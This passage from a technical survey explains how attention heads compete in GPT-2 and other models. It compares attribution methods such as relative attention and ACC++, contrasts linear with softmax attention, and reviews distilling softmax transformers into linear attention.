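GPT-2 Small was 64% accurate with three objects and did worse with more. When the researchers set three inhibition components according to the position of the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose to 86%. With eight objects, the modified model reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The researchers needed the right answer to choose the settings, so these results measure how much the mechanism could do under ideal control. Above about nine objects, the regions that select each object became small and fragmented.

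### Scoring a token against its rivals

Merullo and colleagues already knew which heads to examine. A general method has to find the signals behind an attention weight without that knowledge, including signals that change only the scores of competing positions.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, prepared the ground. A singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix turns the score into a sum over pairs of directions, $u_k$ at the destination and $v_k$ at the source:

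$$s_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_{\text{dest}} \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

They found that on the name task, the features that GPT-2's heads use to communicate often lie along a few of these directions. An analyst can then look for the earlier components that wrote along them, without training any sparse autoencoders.

A year later, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, used this to search for the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. Their measure is relative attention. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, define it as the token's score minus the average score of its $n - 1$ rivals:

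$$r_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

This is Lee's row-centred score multiplied by $n/(n-1)$. It is linear, so each signal's share of it is easy to compute. A token with more than an even share of the attention always has a positive $r_i$, but a positive $r_i$ doesn't guarantee more than an even share. After the swap in the opening example, A has a relative attention of +0.5 but a weight of 0.26, below the even share of one third.

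Like Lee's score, relative attention counts weak rivals as much as strong ones. In the example with Mary, lowering John's score by 3 raises Mary's relative attention by 1.5. If the text had ten more tokens, each with a score of 0, the same change would raise it by only 0.25. But it would still raise Mary's attention weight from 0.45 to 0.80, because John would be the only strong rival.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, fixed this with a successor called ACC++, which works with the actual attention weight. Let $c_{ij}$ be the amount that signal $i$ adds to the score of source token $j$. The method multiplies all the scores by a factor $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, recomputes the softmax weights $w_j(t)$ along the way, and gives signal $i$ this much credit for the weight of token $s$:

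$$\text{credit}_i = \int_0^1 w_s(t)\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j w_j(t)\, c_{ij}\Big)\,dt$$

The bracket compares what the signal does for token $s$ with what it does for the average token, weighted by attention. Strong rivals therefore count more than weak ones. The table applies the three measures to Mary, with an extra signal that adds 5 to every score:

| Signal | Added to Mary, John, BOS | Part of Mary's score | Part of her relative attention | ACC++ credit |
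|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a name" | 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |
| "This name is repeated" | 0, −3, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| Same for every token | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The score alone gives the most credit to a signal that has no effect on attention, and none to the suppression of John. ACC++ corrects both errors. Its credits add up to 0.60, the difference between Mary's weight of 0.94 and the one-third it would get under uniform attention.

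ACC++ then removes signals in order of credit until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed signals form the explanation. For the name task, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times an even share, or 0.83 for three tokens. Removing the "repeated" signal lowers Mary's weight to 0.495, so ACC++ would stop there, and the explanation would contain only that signal. But removing only the "name" signal would lower her weight to 0.49. The explanation is therefore one set of signals that the head needed, and another set may have been just as necessary.

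In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M (2023) and Gemma 2 2B (2024), most of the signals found with ACC++ used a single pair of directions. Its circuits had fewer components and connections than those from relative attention, and they matched the published circuits about as well. Removing the signals changed the models' performance on the name task far more than removing random ones did. Relative attention had already revealed signals that steer heads towards attention sinks, so these methods can trace what keeps a head dormant as well as what activates it.

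### Different signals for different word orders

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for about 3,000 versions of the name task, covering both orders of the names and 15 wordings. For each model, they kept only the prompts it answered correctly. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the repeated name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped mainly by wording.

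GPT-2 uses mover head 9.9 whether the correct name comes first or second, but different signals guide the head's attention in each case. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a feature at "Kelly" described as "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and the match increases the mover head's attention to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the mover head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote and judged these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

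This complicates the idea that inhibition heads lower the repeated name's score. A match on "Kelly" would raise the right name's score instead. The two changes have nearly the same effect on the weights, which depend mostly on the gap between the names' scores. In the earlier example, raising Mary's score from 4 to 7 gives Mary a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.94 when John's score drops from 4 to 1. The difference in attention that Merullo and colleagues measured can't separate these cases either. "Inhibition" accurately describes the change in the repeated name's weight, but not necessarily in its score.

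*Interpretability in the Wild* left open why the inhibition heads attend where they do. It also reported a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, in which some of the heads that directly affect the answer attend to neither name, so the account of GPT-2 Small may not apply to larger models.

### The same heads on ordinary text

All these results come from narrow sets of prompts. Luger and colleagues examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text and concluded that a head's behaviour there "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

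One of the heads they examined was a multiple-choice head from the earlier study. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also helps classify sentiment and process dialogue between two speakers, where it attends to content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and that the model is about to repeat. One such mark is "correct answer". The features for these marks point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The earlier experiment still shows how the head chooses between options, but the label "multiple-choice head" is much too narrow.

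A head that measures the width of lines of text has less closely related functions. It also joins the parts of long words and links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When the researchers tested every year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although attributions for individual years had suggested it would do so across the whole range.

The head most relevant to competition responds to mismatched items. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. After the researchers subtracted the averages, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of foreign cities. The head thus lowers the scores of the country's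 own cities, and the softmax shifts their weight to the foreign one, much as it does with the names in GPT-2.

This pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 87% of its attention to an unrelated "a", to which an earlier head had copied Zambian features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 8%, as the rule predicts. But many other passages didn't clearly fit the rule, and the researchers think they have found only part of what the head does with places.

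Luger and colleagues present four case studies, chosen partly because the heads looked interesting, so "rarely" is an impression, not a measured rate. Some roles do carry over. On ordinary web text, Merullo and colleagues found GPT-2's inhibition heads active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself, which is close to their role in the name task. For the concordance and discordance heads, the evidence covers simple properties and sums, and Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to find out what else these heads check.

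## How linear attention differs from softmax attention

Competition between source tokens takes a lot of computation because a softmax head compares every destination token with every earlier token. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention avoids this by replacing the exponential with a function that lets the head add up its source tokens before using the query.

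### Sums instead of comparisons

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, begin with a general form of attention, in which a source token's weight is its similarity to the query divided by the sum of all the similarities. In softmax attention, the similarity is the exponentiated score. In linear attention, it is $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j)$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns a query or key into another vector of fixed length. (These features have nothing to do with the interpretable features of the previous section.) Since $\phi(q)$ appears in every term, it can come out of the sums. Before $W_O$, the head's output is

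$$\frac{\sum_j \big(\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j)\big)\,v_j}{\sum_j \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j)} = \frac{S\,\phi(q)}{z\cdot\phi(q)}, \qquad S = \sum_j v_j\,\phi(k_j)^\top, \quad z = \sum_j \phi(k_j)$$

The head only has to store $S$ and $z$. It adds each new token's contribution to both and can then discard that token's key and value. With 64 dimensions for keys, values and features, $S$ has 4,096 entries and $z$ has 64, however long the text is, whereas a softmax head has to store 128 numbers for every token. Each token takes the same amount of work, so the total computation in linear attention grows in proportion to the text's length. The head becomes a recurrent network, which processes one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size.

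The exponential also has a feature map, but it has infinitely many dimensions, so this method can't reproduce the softmax exactly. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a simple map that replaces each coordinate $x$ with $x + 1$ if it is positive and with $e^x$ if it is negative, which keeps the features, and therefore the weights, positive. In 2020 their models performed about as well as softmax models at generating images and recognising speech. Language has proved harder for linear attention. *Don't Read Everything* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer versions have closed much of the gap in general language modelling but still trail softmax models at retrieving a particular item from a text.

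### A best match that cannot dominate

In this example, the query is (2, 0) and the three source tokens again have scores of 2, 1 and 0, without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The feature map turns the query into (3, 1).

| Source token | Key | Softmax weight | Features of the key | Product with (3, 1) | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.67 | (2, 1) | 7 | 0.40 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | 0.24 | (1.5, 1) | 5.5 | 0.31 |
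| C | (0, 1) | 0.09 | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.29 |

A softmax head can sharpen these weights by enlarging the query. With a query of (20, 0), A gets more than 0.9999 of the attention. Under linear attention A gets 0.44, and no query in that direction raises it above 4/9. Enlarging the keys as well raises A's weight a little, but never to more than twice B's, because A's key is only twice as long as B's. Under the softmax, the ratio of A's weight to B's grows exponentially with the gap between their scores.

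Better-placed keys would be easier to separate. Strongly negative coordinates have features close to zero, so keys that point in opposite directions barely overlap. But only a few keys can be separated this well. If the feature map has $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ source tokens in a text can each get more than half the attention from a query of their own. The proof uses a square table of the products of query and key feature vectors, with one row for each of these queries and one column for each of their tokens. Every diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row combined, so the table has full rank. Products of $m$-dimensional vectors form a table of rank at most $m$, so it can't have more than $m$ rows. The softmax has no such limit, as the earlier example of vocabulary items spaced around a circle shows.

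### With and without the denominator

Linear attention is named for its compute, which grows linearly with the length of the text. Its output isn't a linear function of the residual stream, because changing a source token changes both its key and its value, and the formula multiplies the two. A head with a frozen attention pattern is linear in its values because it keeps its recorded softmax weights, whereas linear attention recomputes its weights for every text.

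Many newer versions of linear attention leave out the denominator. The form that Le and colleagues describe as the simplest and most common also leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the output is $Sq$, with $S = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$. To compare all these cases, we give B a better key, (1.5, 0), which raises its score from 1 to 3. For the version without a denominator, the table uses the feature map above and shows the number that multiplies A's value.

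| Type of attention | A before the change | A after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Frozen softmax pattern | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Linear, with denominator | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Linear, without denominator | 7 | 7 |

When linear attention has a denominator, source tokens still compete, but B reduces A's weight much less than it does under the softmax. *LAWCAT* (2025) says that the sum in this denominator merely aggregates the keys' features, without the strong competitive effect of the softmax's denominator. The competition is indeed weaker, but some remains.

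In linear attention without a denominator, each source token's contribution depends only on that token and the destination token, so a one-layer model that uses it is a sum of skip-trigrams (again leaving aside layer normalization). By the earlier proof, such a model can't solve Shlegeris's four-string task, however many heads it has. Linear attention with a denominator can solve it, because the query at Q is the same in all four strings and sufficiently long keys can give the source tokens weights in the same proportions as his softmax heads do.

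Two refinements of linear attention bring back some interaction between tokens. Gated linear attention (GLA) shrinks the stored sum at each step by a factor that depends on the current token, and Gated DeltaNet also partly overwrites the value stored under an earlier, similar key. A later token can therefore weaken an earlier one's contribution. But this happens when the head stores the later token, so the amount of weakening can't depend on future queries.

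### Different queries with the same weights

In the example, the query (5, 1) has features (6, 2), which are twice those of the query (2, 0). The factor of two cancels in the division, so linear attention gives both queries weights of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. Under the softmax, the weights for (5, 1) are 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

Han, Pu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bridging the Divide* that some pair of different queries must get the same attention weights if the feature map $\phi$ is continuous and has as many output dimensions as input dimensions, and the head divides by the sum. Linear attention of this kind is therefore not injective, meaning that different inputs don't always give different outputs. Dividing by the sum removes everything about a query's feature vector except its direction. The queries fill $d$ dimensions, but the directions of a $d$-dimensional vector fill only $d - 1$,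 so a continuous map can't give every query a feature vector with its own direction.

Softmax attention is injective, meaning that different queries get different weights, as long as the keys don't all lie in one hyperplane. Two queries $p$ and $q$ get the same weights only if their scores differ by a constant, so $(p - q)\cdot k_j$ must be the same for every key. If $p$ and $q$ are different, this puts all the keys in one hyperplane. Han and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, which is reasonable with thousands of 32-dimensional keys.

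The proof depends on its assumption about dimensions. If a map already distinguishes all queries, adding one feature that is always 1 means the proof no longer applies, because two different feature vectors that end in 1 can't be multiples of each other. Different queries then get different linear weights, if the keys are varied enough, but the weights may still be too flat.

Han and colleagues looked for such confusions in DeiT-T, a small image classifier, counting two vectors as equal if their difference was shorter than 0.001. Almost no image produced any with softmax attention, but many produced more than 32 with linear attention. When they passed the softmax model's queries through functions that merge different queries, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.6% or 69.9%, depending on the function. But these functions also fix the length of every query, which limits how sharp the attention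 can get and may account for part of the loss.

Their remedy, InLine attention, replaces the division with a subtraction:

$$w_j = \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_i) + \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of source tokens. The weights still sum to one, but some of them can be negative. Apart from the last term, this is Lee's row-centred score, computed from features. They tested it in Swin-T, a larger image classifier:

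| Feature map | Accuracy with division | Accuracy with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Learned linear map, then ReLU | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5% | 79.8% |
| None | 0.2% | 80.2% |

The striking results in the last two rows are poor evidence for injectivity. These maps allow negative products, so the denominator can come close to zero and make the weights explode, which is enough to ruin training. Han and colleagues instead blame extreme confusion, since $q$ and $-q$ get the same weights without a feature map. The ReLU rows are better evidence because their products can't be negative.

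Even with subtraction, linear attention didn't reach the ordinary softmax model's 81.3%. Han and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to softmax attention giving more weight to nearby parts of the image. Hiding each query's 7×7 neighbourhood cut the softmax DeiT-T's accuracy to 9.0%, while hiding 49 random positions left it at 71.1%. Linear attention beat the softmax model only after they added a separate term for the nearest neighbours, which the softmax model didn't have. Swin-T with InLine attention then reached 82.4%.

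### Removing the softmax's parts one at a time

Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, took softmax attention apart by writing it as a recurrent network. They expand the exponential as a Taylor series:

$$e^{q\cdot k} = 1 + q\cdot k + \frac{(q\cdot k)^2}{2} + \frac{(q\cdot k)^3}{6} + \dots$$

In the Taylor series of $\exp(q\cdot k)$, the term $q\cdot k$ alone gives linear attention without a feature map. The square $(q\cdot k)^2$ is the dot product of two vectors, one containing every product of two coordinates of $q$ and the other containing the same products for $k$. Higher powers work the same way with products of three or more coordinates. Each term is therefore a linear attention head, which is a recurrent network with its own stored sum. Softmax attention adds the outputs of infinitely many of these networks and divides by the softmax denominator.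 For 64-dimensional keys and values, the stored sum has 4,096 entries for the first power, about 262,000 for the second and about 17 million for the third.

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, stopping the Taylor series of the exponential after the first power gives 3, 2 and 1, and stopping after the second gives 5, 2.5 and 1. The full exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. In language models with about 300 million parameters, Mongaras and Larson found that ten powers gave almost the same training loss as the softmax. This probably depends partly on the scores in these models being small, since ten powers recover only 58% of the exponential of a score of 10.

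They then changed one part at a time in similar models, mostly trained on texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide the output vector by its own length instead of by the softmax's denominator | Same loss as the softmax |
| Divide by the number of tokens instead | Similar loss, but unstable training |
| Divide by the number of tokens and multiply by a learned gate | Slightly higher loss, some instability |
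| Keep the denominator but treat it as a constant when computing gradients | Much higher loss |
| Replace the exponential with ReLU features, with a gate or a rescaled output | Much higher loss |

The exponential mattered most. No substitute for the denominator made up for removing the exponential, but any of the vector norms tested could replace the denominator. The rescaled version also matched the softmax at about 2 billion parameters and, separately, on texts of 4,096 tokens. The result for constant gradients is consistent with these findings. That model still divided by the denominator, but it was trained with incorrect gradients, which left out how raising one token's score lowers the other tokens' weights.

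The denominator is one positive number that divides the whole output, so removing it changes the output's length but not its direction. After rescaling, A's contribution relative to B's is exactly what it was under the softmax, so removing the denominator doesn't show that competition is unnecessary. When applied to each head separately, one of their variants is the same function as Li and colleagues' head-wise RMSNorm, because the denominator cancels when the output is rescaled.

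As with that method, a head can no longer use a token with a value of zero as a default position. Such a token also can't block other tokens, because it no longer has any effect. To block them, a token would have to write a long vector in a direction that later layers ignore. The experiments measured the average error in predicting text, which may hardly reflect these changes.

Models with similar average error can also differ in retrieval. Shen and colleagues (2024) compared softmax models with linear alternatives at sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds did about equally well on language tasks, but the softmax models were consistently better at finding a fact in a long text. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) reproduces these results and explains them with a simple task, in which the right answer depends on one token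 at an unknown position and a hidden direction gives clues about which token it is.

In the task Duranthon and colleagues studied, each token's probability of being the relevant one, given the whole text, is exactly a softmax of the tokens' projections on the hidden direction. The best possible prediction weights each token's value by that probability. A softmax head can make this prediction, but linear attention, which here means weights of one plus the score and no denominator, can't. They also compared other functions and concluded that both the exponential and the normalization contribute to the softmax's advantage. The task suits the softmax by construction, since the clues follow an exponential rule, but it shows an effect of the denominator that an average loss could easily miss.

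### Competition between heads instead of tokens

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Linear Attention*, try to restore competition without giving up the fixed-size state. They apply a softmax across the heads of a layer, of which there are only a few. Each source token divides one unit of weight among the heads, which determines how strongly each head stores it. Each destination token does the same to determine how strongly it reads from each head. Head $h$ then writes

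$$g_h(q)\sum_j g'_h(k_j)\,\big(\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j)\big)\,v_j$$

where $g_h$ and $g'_h$ are the reading and storing weights. Information passes through a head only if both are large. A longer query can also make the reading weights sharper, so a model can express confidence in a way that linear attention with ReLU features and a denominator can't.

They added this to three kinds of linear attention in models with 340 million parameters. RetNet, the simplest of the three, shrinks its stored sum at a fixed rate. Retrieval accuracy is an average over three tasks that require finding information in a text. Lower perplexity is better.

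| Model | Retrieval accuracy | With competition between heads | Perplexity | With competition between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 20.0% | 24.4% | 29.6 | 27.8 |
| GLA | 19.2% | 26.9% | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 34.9% | 35.2% | 24.2 | 24.0 |
| Softmax transformer | 49.5% | – | 24.6 | – |

The gains in perplexity are consistent, but the softmax model remains far ahead on retrieval. Results on artificial search tasks were less consistent. In Xu and colleagues' tests on texts of 4,000 tokens, modifying Gated DeltaNet raised its accuracy at finding a random identifier from 0% to 46.6% but lowered its accuracy at finding a number from 67.8% to 57.0%. The gain on identifiers may be partly due to a weak baseline. Their unmodified Gated DeltaNet found 3.6% of identifiers even in texts of 1,000 tokens, whereas Le and colleagues' somewhat larger one found 56.2%.

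Tokens within a head still don't compete. Xu and colleagues show that the extra weights can be absorbed into the feature maps, which gives ordinary linear attention without a denominator. If a hundred irrelevant tokens are assigned to the same head as the relevant one, the head adds up all their contributions, and a better match doesn't reduce any of them. In a one-layer model, the result is still a sum of skip-trigrams.

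Le and colleagues change the query instead, and this does make a token's score depend on the other tokens. Their head keeps a running covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the directions in which the stored keys vary most, and shortens the query along those directions before reading. Source token $j$ then has the score

$$k_j\cdot q - \lambda\, k_j^\top \Sigma\, q$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the query. The correction helps if the irrelevant keys vary mainly in a few shared directions and the right key lies outside them. In GLA models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised accuracy at finding an identifier in 4,000 tokens from 29.2% to 64.8%, compared with 82.2% for a softmax transformer. It also made text generation about 35% slower, and it can suppress the right token if that token resembles the common ones. Because $\Sigma$ is an average over all the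 keys so far, one new token hardly changes it in a long text, so a single strong rival can't push another token out as B did.

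## Distilling softmax transformers into linear attention

Most of the linear attention models described so far were trained from scratch, but distillation converts an existing softmax model. The original model (the teacher) stays fixed while a copy with linear attention (the student) is trained to reproduce what the teacher computes.

Distillation is attractive because it takes much less training than building a model from scratch. Llama 3 8B (2024) was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *LoLCATs* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) converted it with 40 million, in about six and a half hours on a single GPU. The student starts with the teacher's embeddings, MLP layers and attention matrices, so only the feature maps have to be learned from scratch. After the conversion, the memory a head needs for past tokens no longer grows with the length of the text.

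### Weights, outputs or predictions

A student can learn to match the teacher's attention weights, the outputs of its attention layers or its final predictions. Let $w_j$ be the teacher's weights and $\hat w_j$ the student's. For one destination token, the usual loss for matching weights is the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_j w_j \log \hat w_j$$

For matching outputs, it is the squared distance between what the two heads write:

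$$\Big\| \sum_j w_j v_j - \sum_j \hat w_j v_j \Big\|^2$$

For matching predictions, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities $p$ and $\hat p$ that the two models give each possible next token $y$:

$$\sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\hat p(y)}$$

These losses tolerate different errors. In the running example, the softmax weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the linear weights were 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. If only A affects a logit, the student adds 2.4 to it where the teacher adds 4.0, and the weight loss and output loss are both above zero. If A, B and C all carried the same value, the outputs would be identical, so the output loss would be zero, but the weight loss would be as high as before. Matching outputs also needs less memory than matching weights, because a text of $n$ tokens has about $n^2$ attention weights per head but only $n$ outputs.

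Training the student to match the teacher's predictions leaves it the most freedom, since it may compute them in a different way. Matching predictions therefore don't show that linear attention reproduced the teacher's heads.

### Replacing one layer at a time

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used output matching to test whether trained softmax layers were already behaving like linear attention. Their transformers had seven attention layers and learned to predict sequences of vectors. In each sequence, the next vector $s_{t+1}$ was a fixed matrix times the current one, $s_t$, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the model had to work it out from the earlier vectors. The test has four steps:

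1. Run the trained transformer on training sequences and record what one softmax layer receives and writes.
2. Train a linear attention layer to write the same outputs from the same inputs, using the squared error.
3. Put the linear layer in place of the softmax layer and leave the rest of the model alone.
4. Measure the prediction error on new sequences and compare it with the original model's.

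When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first barely changed the error, but replacing the first layer increased it substantially. The first layer copies the previous vector into the current position, which requires attention to a single source token.

Linear attention suits the later layers because the task itself is linear. Suppose the model estimates the unknown matrix by starting from zero and taking one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared prediction errors so far. Its next prediction is then

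$$\eta \sum_{j<t} s_{j+1}\,(s_j \cdot s_t)$$

This is linear attention without a feature map or a denominator. The current vector is the query, each past vector is a key, and the vector that followed it is the value. The first layer makes this possible by copying each vector next to its successor. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained layer of linear attention carries out almost exactly this step, and that the full softmax models perform like several refined steps in a row.

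An induction head uses the same keys and values but with sharp weights, so it copies what followed the closest match. That works when some earlier vector lies near the current one, which becomes unlikely as the number of dimensions grows. Von Oswald and colleagues confirmed that softmax-weighted matching predicts less accurately with more dimensions, while least-squares estimation hardly gets worse. The linear method therefore suited their models.

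Training on language favors this much less, because words repeat exactly and the right continuation often depends on one earlier token rather than a weighted sum of all of them. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their sequences are continuous and lack the deep hierarchical structure of language. The test also replaced only one layer at a time, so small errors couldn't build up across layers.

### How many features a layer needs

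Converting a transformer also requires choosing the number of features, $m$, in each feature map. Earlier methods used the same number in every layer. *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention* (Nishikawa, Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) instead uses the queries and keys each layer produces on real text to estimate how many features that layer needs.

They sample queries and keys from a head and fill a square table, $G$, with the exponentiated score of every pair. If $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ are the table's eigenvalues and $\lambda$ is the tolerated error, the degrees of freedom are

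$$N_\lambda = \operatorname{tr}\, G(G + \lambda I)^{-1} = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \lambda}$$

An eigenvalue far above $\lambda$ adds nearly 1 to this sum, and one far below it adds nearly 0. With eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1, the sum is about 2. The sum is a soft version of the table's rank, which limited how many tokens linear attention could single out. Nishikawa and colleagues proved that, if the features come from an ideal distribution, the number needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this sum. That distribution is hard to compute, so they train the features instead.

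The estimates vary widely between layers. With an average of 64 features per layer, layer 2 of GPT-2 (2019) gets 182 and layer 9 gets 28. With an average of 128, the first layer of Pythia-1B (2023) gets 277 and the last gets 9. Heads within a layer differ even more. In GPT-2's first layer, one head has 150 degrees of freedom and no other has more than about 16. All heads in a layer share one dimension for efficiency, so the head with the most degrees of freedom determines it. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) reports a related pattern in Qwen3, a newer family of models, where the singular values in the attention modules fall off rapidly.

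Nishikawa and colleagues fine-tuned each converted model on seven short question-answering tasks. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Model and training loss | Original | Same number of features in every layer | Number set by degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, attention weights | 42.7% | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-2, exponentiated scores | 42.7% | 39.8% | 39.7% |
| GPT-2, next-token prediction | 42.7% | 41.4% | 41.8% |
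| Pythia-1B, attention weights | 42.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% |

The choice of dimensions helps in three of the four rows of the table. The exception is the method that minimizes the squared error in the exponentials $e^{s_j}$ before dividing by their sum. One likely reason for its poor result is that this loss, unlike the softmax, changes when the same amount is added to every score in an attention row. Adding 5 multiplies the exponentials by about 148, so attention rows with high scores dominate the training.

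These gains are small, and guessing would average about 36% on these tasks. The questions are also too short to test whether a converted model can find information in a long text.

### Hedgehog and sharp weights

Hedgehog, a learned feature map from 2024, starts from the observation that earlier feature maps lacked two properties of the softmax. Their weights weren't sharp enough and didn't rise steadily with the score. The simple map in the previous section has both faults. It gave A, with a score of 2, a product of 7. For the same query, a source token with the key (0, 5) has a score of 0, but its features are (1, 6). Their product with the query's features, (3, 1), is 9, so this token gets a larger weight than A despite its lower score.

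Hedgehog first multiplies the query by a learned matrix. It then applies a softmax across the coordinates of the result, and another across the same coordinates with their signs reversed, and joins the two lists:

$$\phi(q) = \big[\operatorname{softmax}(Wq),\; \operatorname{softmax}(-Wq)\big]$$

Keys go through the same steps with their own matrix. This softmax runs over one token's features rather than over source tokens, so the head can still sum over source tokens in advance.

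If the learned matrices leave a query of (4, 0) and keys of (4, 0) and (0, 4) unchanged, the simple map weights the two source tokens 2.6 to 1, and Hedgehog's map weights them 27 to 1. Softmax attention, without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, weights them nearly 9 million to 1. Training on the teacher's attention weights adjusts the matrices so that the student's weights follow the scores more closely, but the rank limit remains 128 source tokens for 128 features.

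Training on attention weights may be enough on short texts. *Flexformer* (2026) describes converting RoBERTa, a text encoder with 125 million parameters, on a set of sentence-classification tasks. After training on attention weights, Hedgehog and a similar learned feature map nearly matched the softmax model. Feature maps that give an unbiased estimate of the exponential did much worse. Such an estimate is right on average over random features, but it can be far off for any one set of them.

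In Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that linear layers with learned features still reproduced the outputs of softmax layers less accurately where the softmax attention was sharper, meaning lower in entropy. Errors were also concentrated in the later layers when all layers were trained together. *On-the-Fly Adaptive Distillation of Transformer to Dual-State Linear Attention* (2025) examines how the mismatch between softmax and linear attention patterns varies by layer and head, and tries to correct it by scaling.

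### Converting Llama and Mistral

Zhang and colleagues' method has two stages. The first trains only the feature maps, so that each layer's outputs match those of the teacher's layer. Each layer receives the teacher's inputs during this stage, so errors in one layer don't affect the training of the next. The second stage trains the whole student to predict the next token, but changes the attention matrices only by small low-rank corrections (a technique called LoRA).

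The second stage is essential because layers that each came close to the original still made a poor model when combined. After the first stage, the versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B (2023) converted with Hedgehog features alone had perplexities of 61 and 19 on instruction-following text. The second stage lowered these to 3.9 and 3.0.

Even then, Llama's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept softmax attention for the most recent 64 tokens and used linear attention for everything older. They tested each part of the method on Llama 3 8B:

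| Version | MMLU | Average of six tasks, including MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% | 72.0% |
| Linear attention, next-token training only | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| Linear attention, outputs matched first | 23.8% | 55.3% |
| With the softmax window, next-token training only | 45.8% | 68.8% |
| With the softmax window, outputs matched first | 52.8% | 70.7% |

The window accounts for more of the recovery than the output matching does, so the result is weaker evidence about linear attention than the word "linearized" implies. In a separate comparison, though, widening the window from 64 to 256 tokens lowered the MMLU score from 50.3% to 41.5%.

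Recent and older tokens share one denominator in this design, but they don't compete as they would in a softmax. The formula subtracts the highest recent score from all the recent scores before exponentiating them, so the highest-scoring recent token always contributes the same amount to the denominator. If its score rises, the other recent tokens lose weight, but the older ones don't.

The gap on MMLU also remained in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) fell from 78.8% to 67.7%, and the 405B version from 83.0% to 72.2%. Without the first stage, which matches outputs, the two models scored only 28.7% and 33.9%.

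The fine-tuning in the second stage apparently helps mainly by adapting the heads' outputs to the new attention weights, and less by improving the weights. Correcting only $W_V$ gave Llama 3 8B an average of 74.2% on the five tasks other than MMLU, the same as correcting all four attention matrices. Correcting only $W_Q$ gave 72.7%, and correcting only $W_K$ gave 72.3%.

Matching the teacher doesn't always help. *SilverSpoon-KD* (2026) converts GPT-2 Small to the same mixture of window and linear attention, with all the copied weights frozen. Distillation alone gave a higher perplexity than training without it, which reached 53.5. This result comes from one small model, and freezing the weights prevents the repair that fine-tuning $W_V$ provides.

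Linear attention can also serve as an intermediate step in converting a softmax transformer to another architecture. Direct conversion to Mamba, a recurrent architecture that also keeps a fixed-size state, has often failed to preserve the teacher's performance. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) instead first distills softmax attention into linear attention based on Hedgehog, then uses the resulting weights to initialize Mamba.

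### Tests on long texts

Converted models save the most memory on long texts, but short exam questions are a poor test of how well they handle such texts. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested several published conversions on mathematics and on finding facts hidden in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

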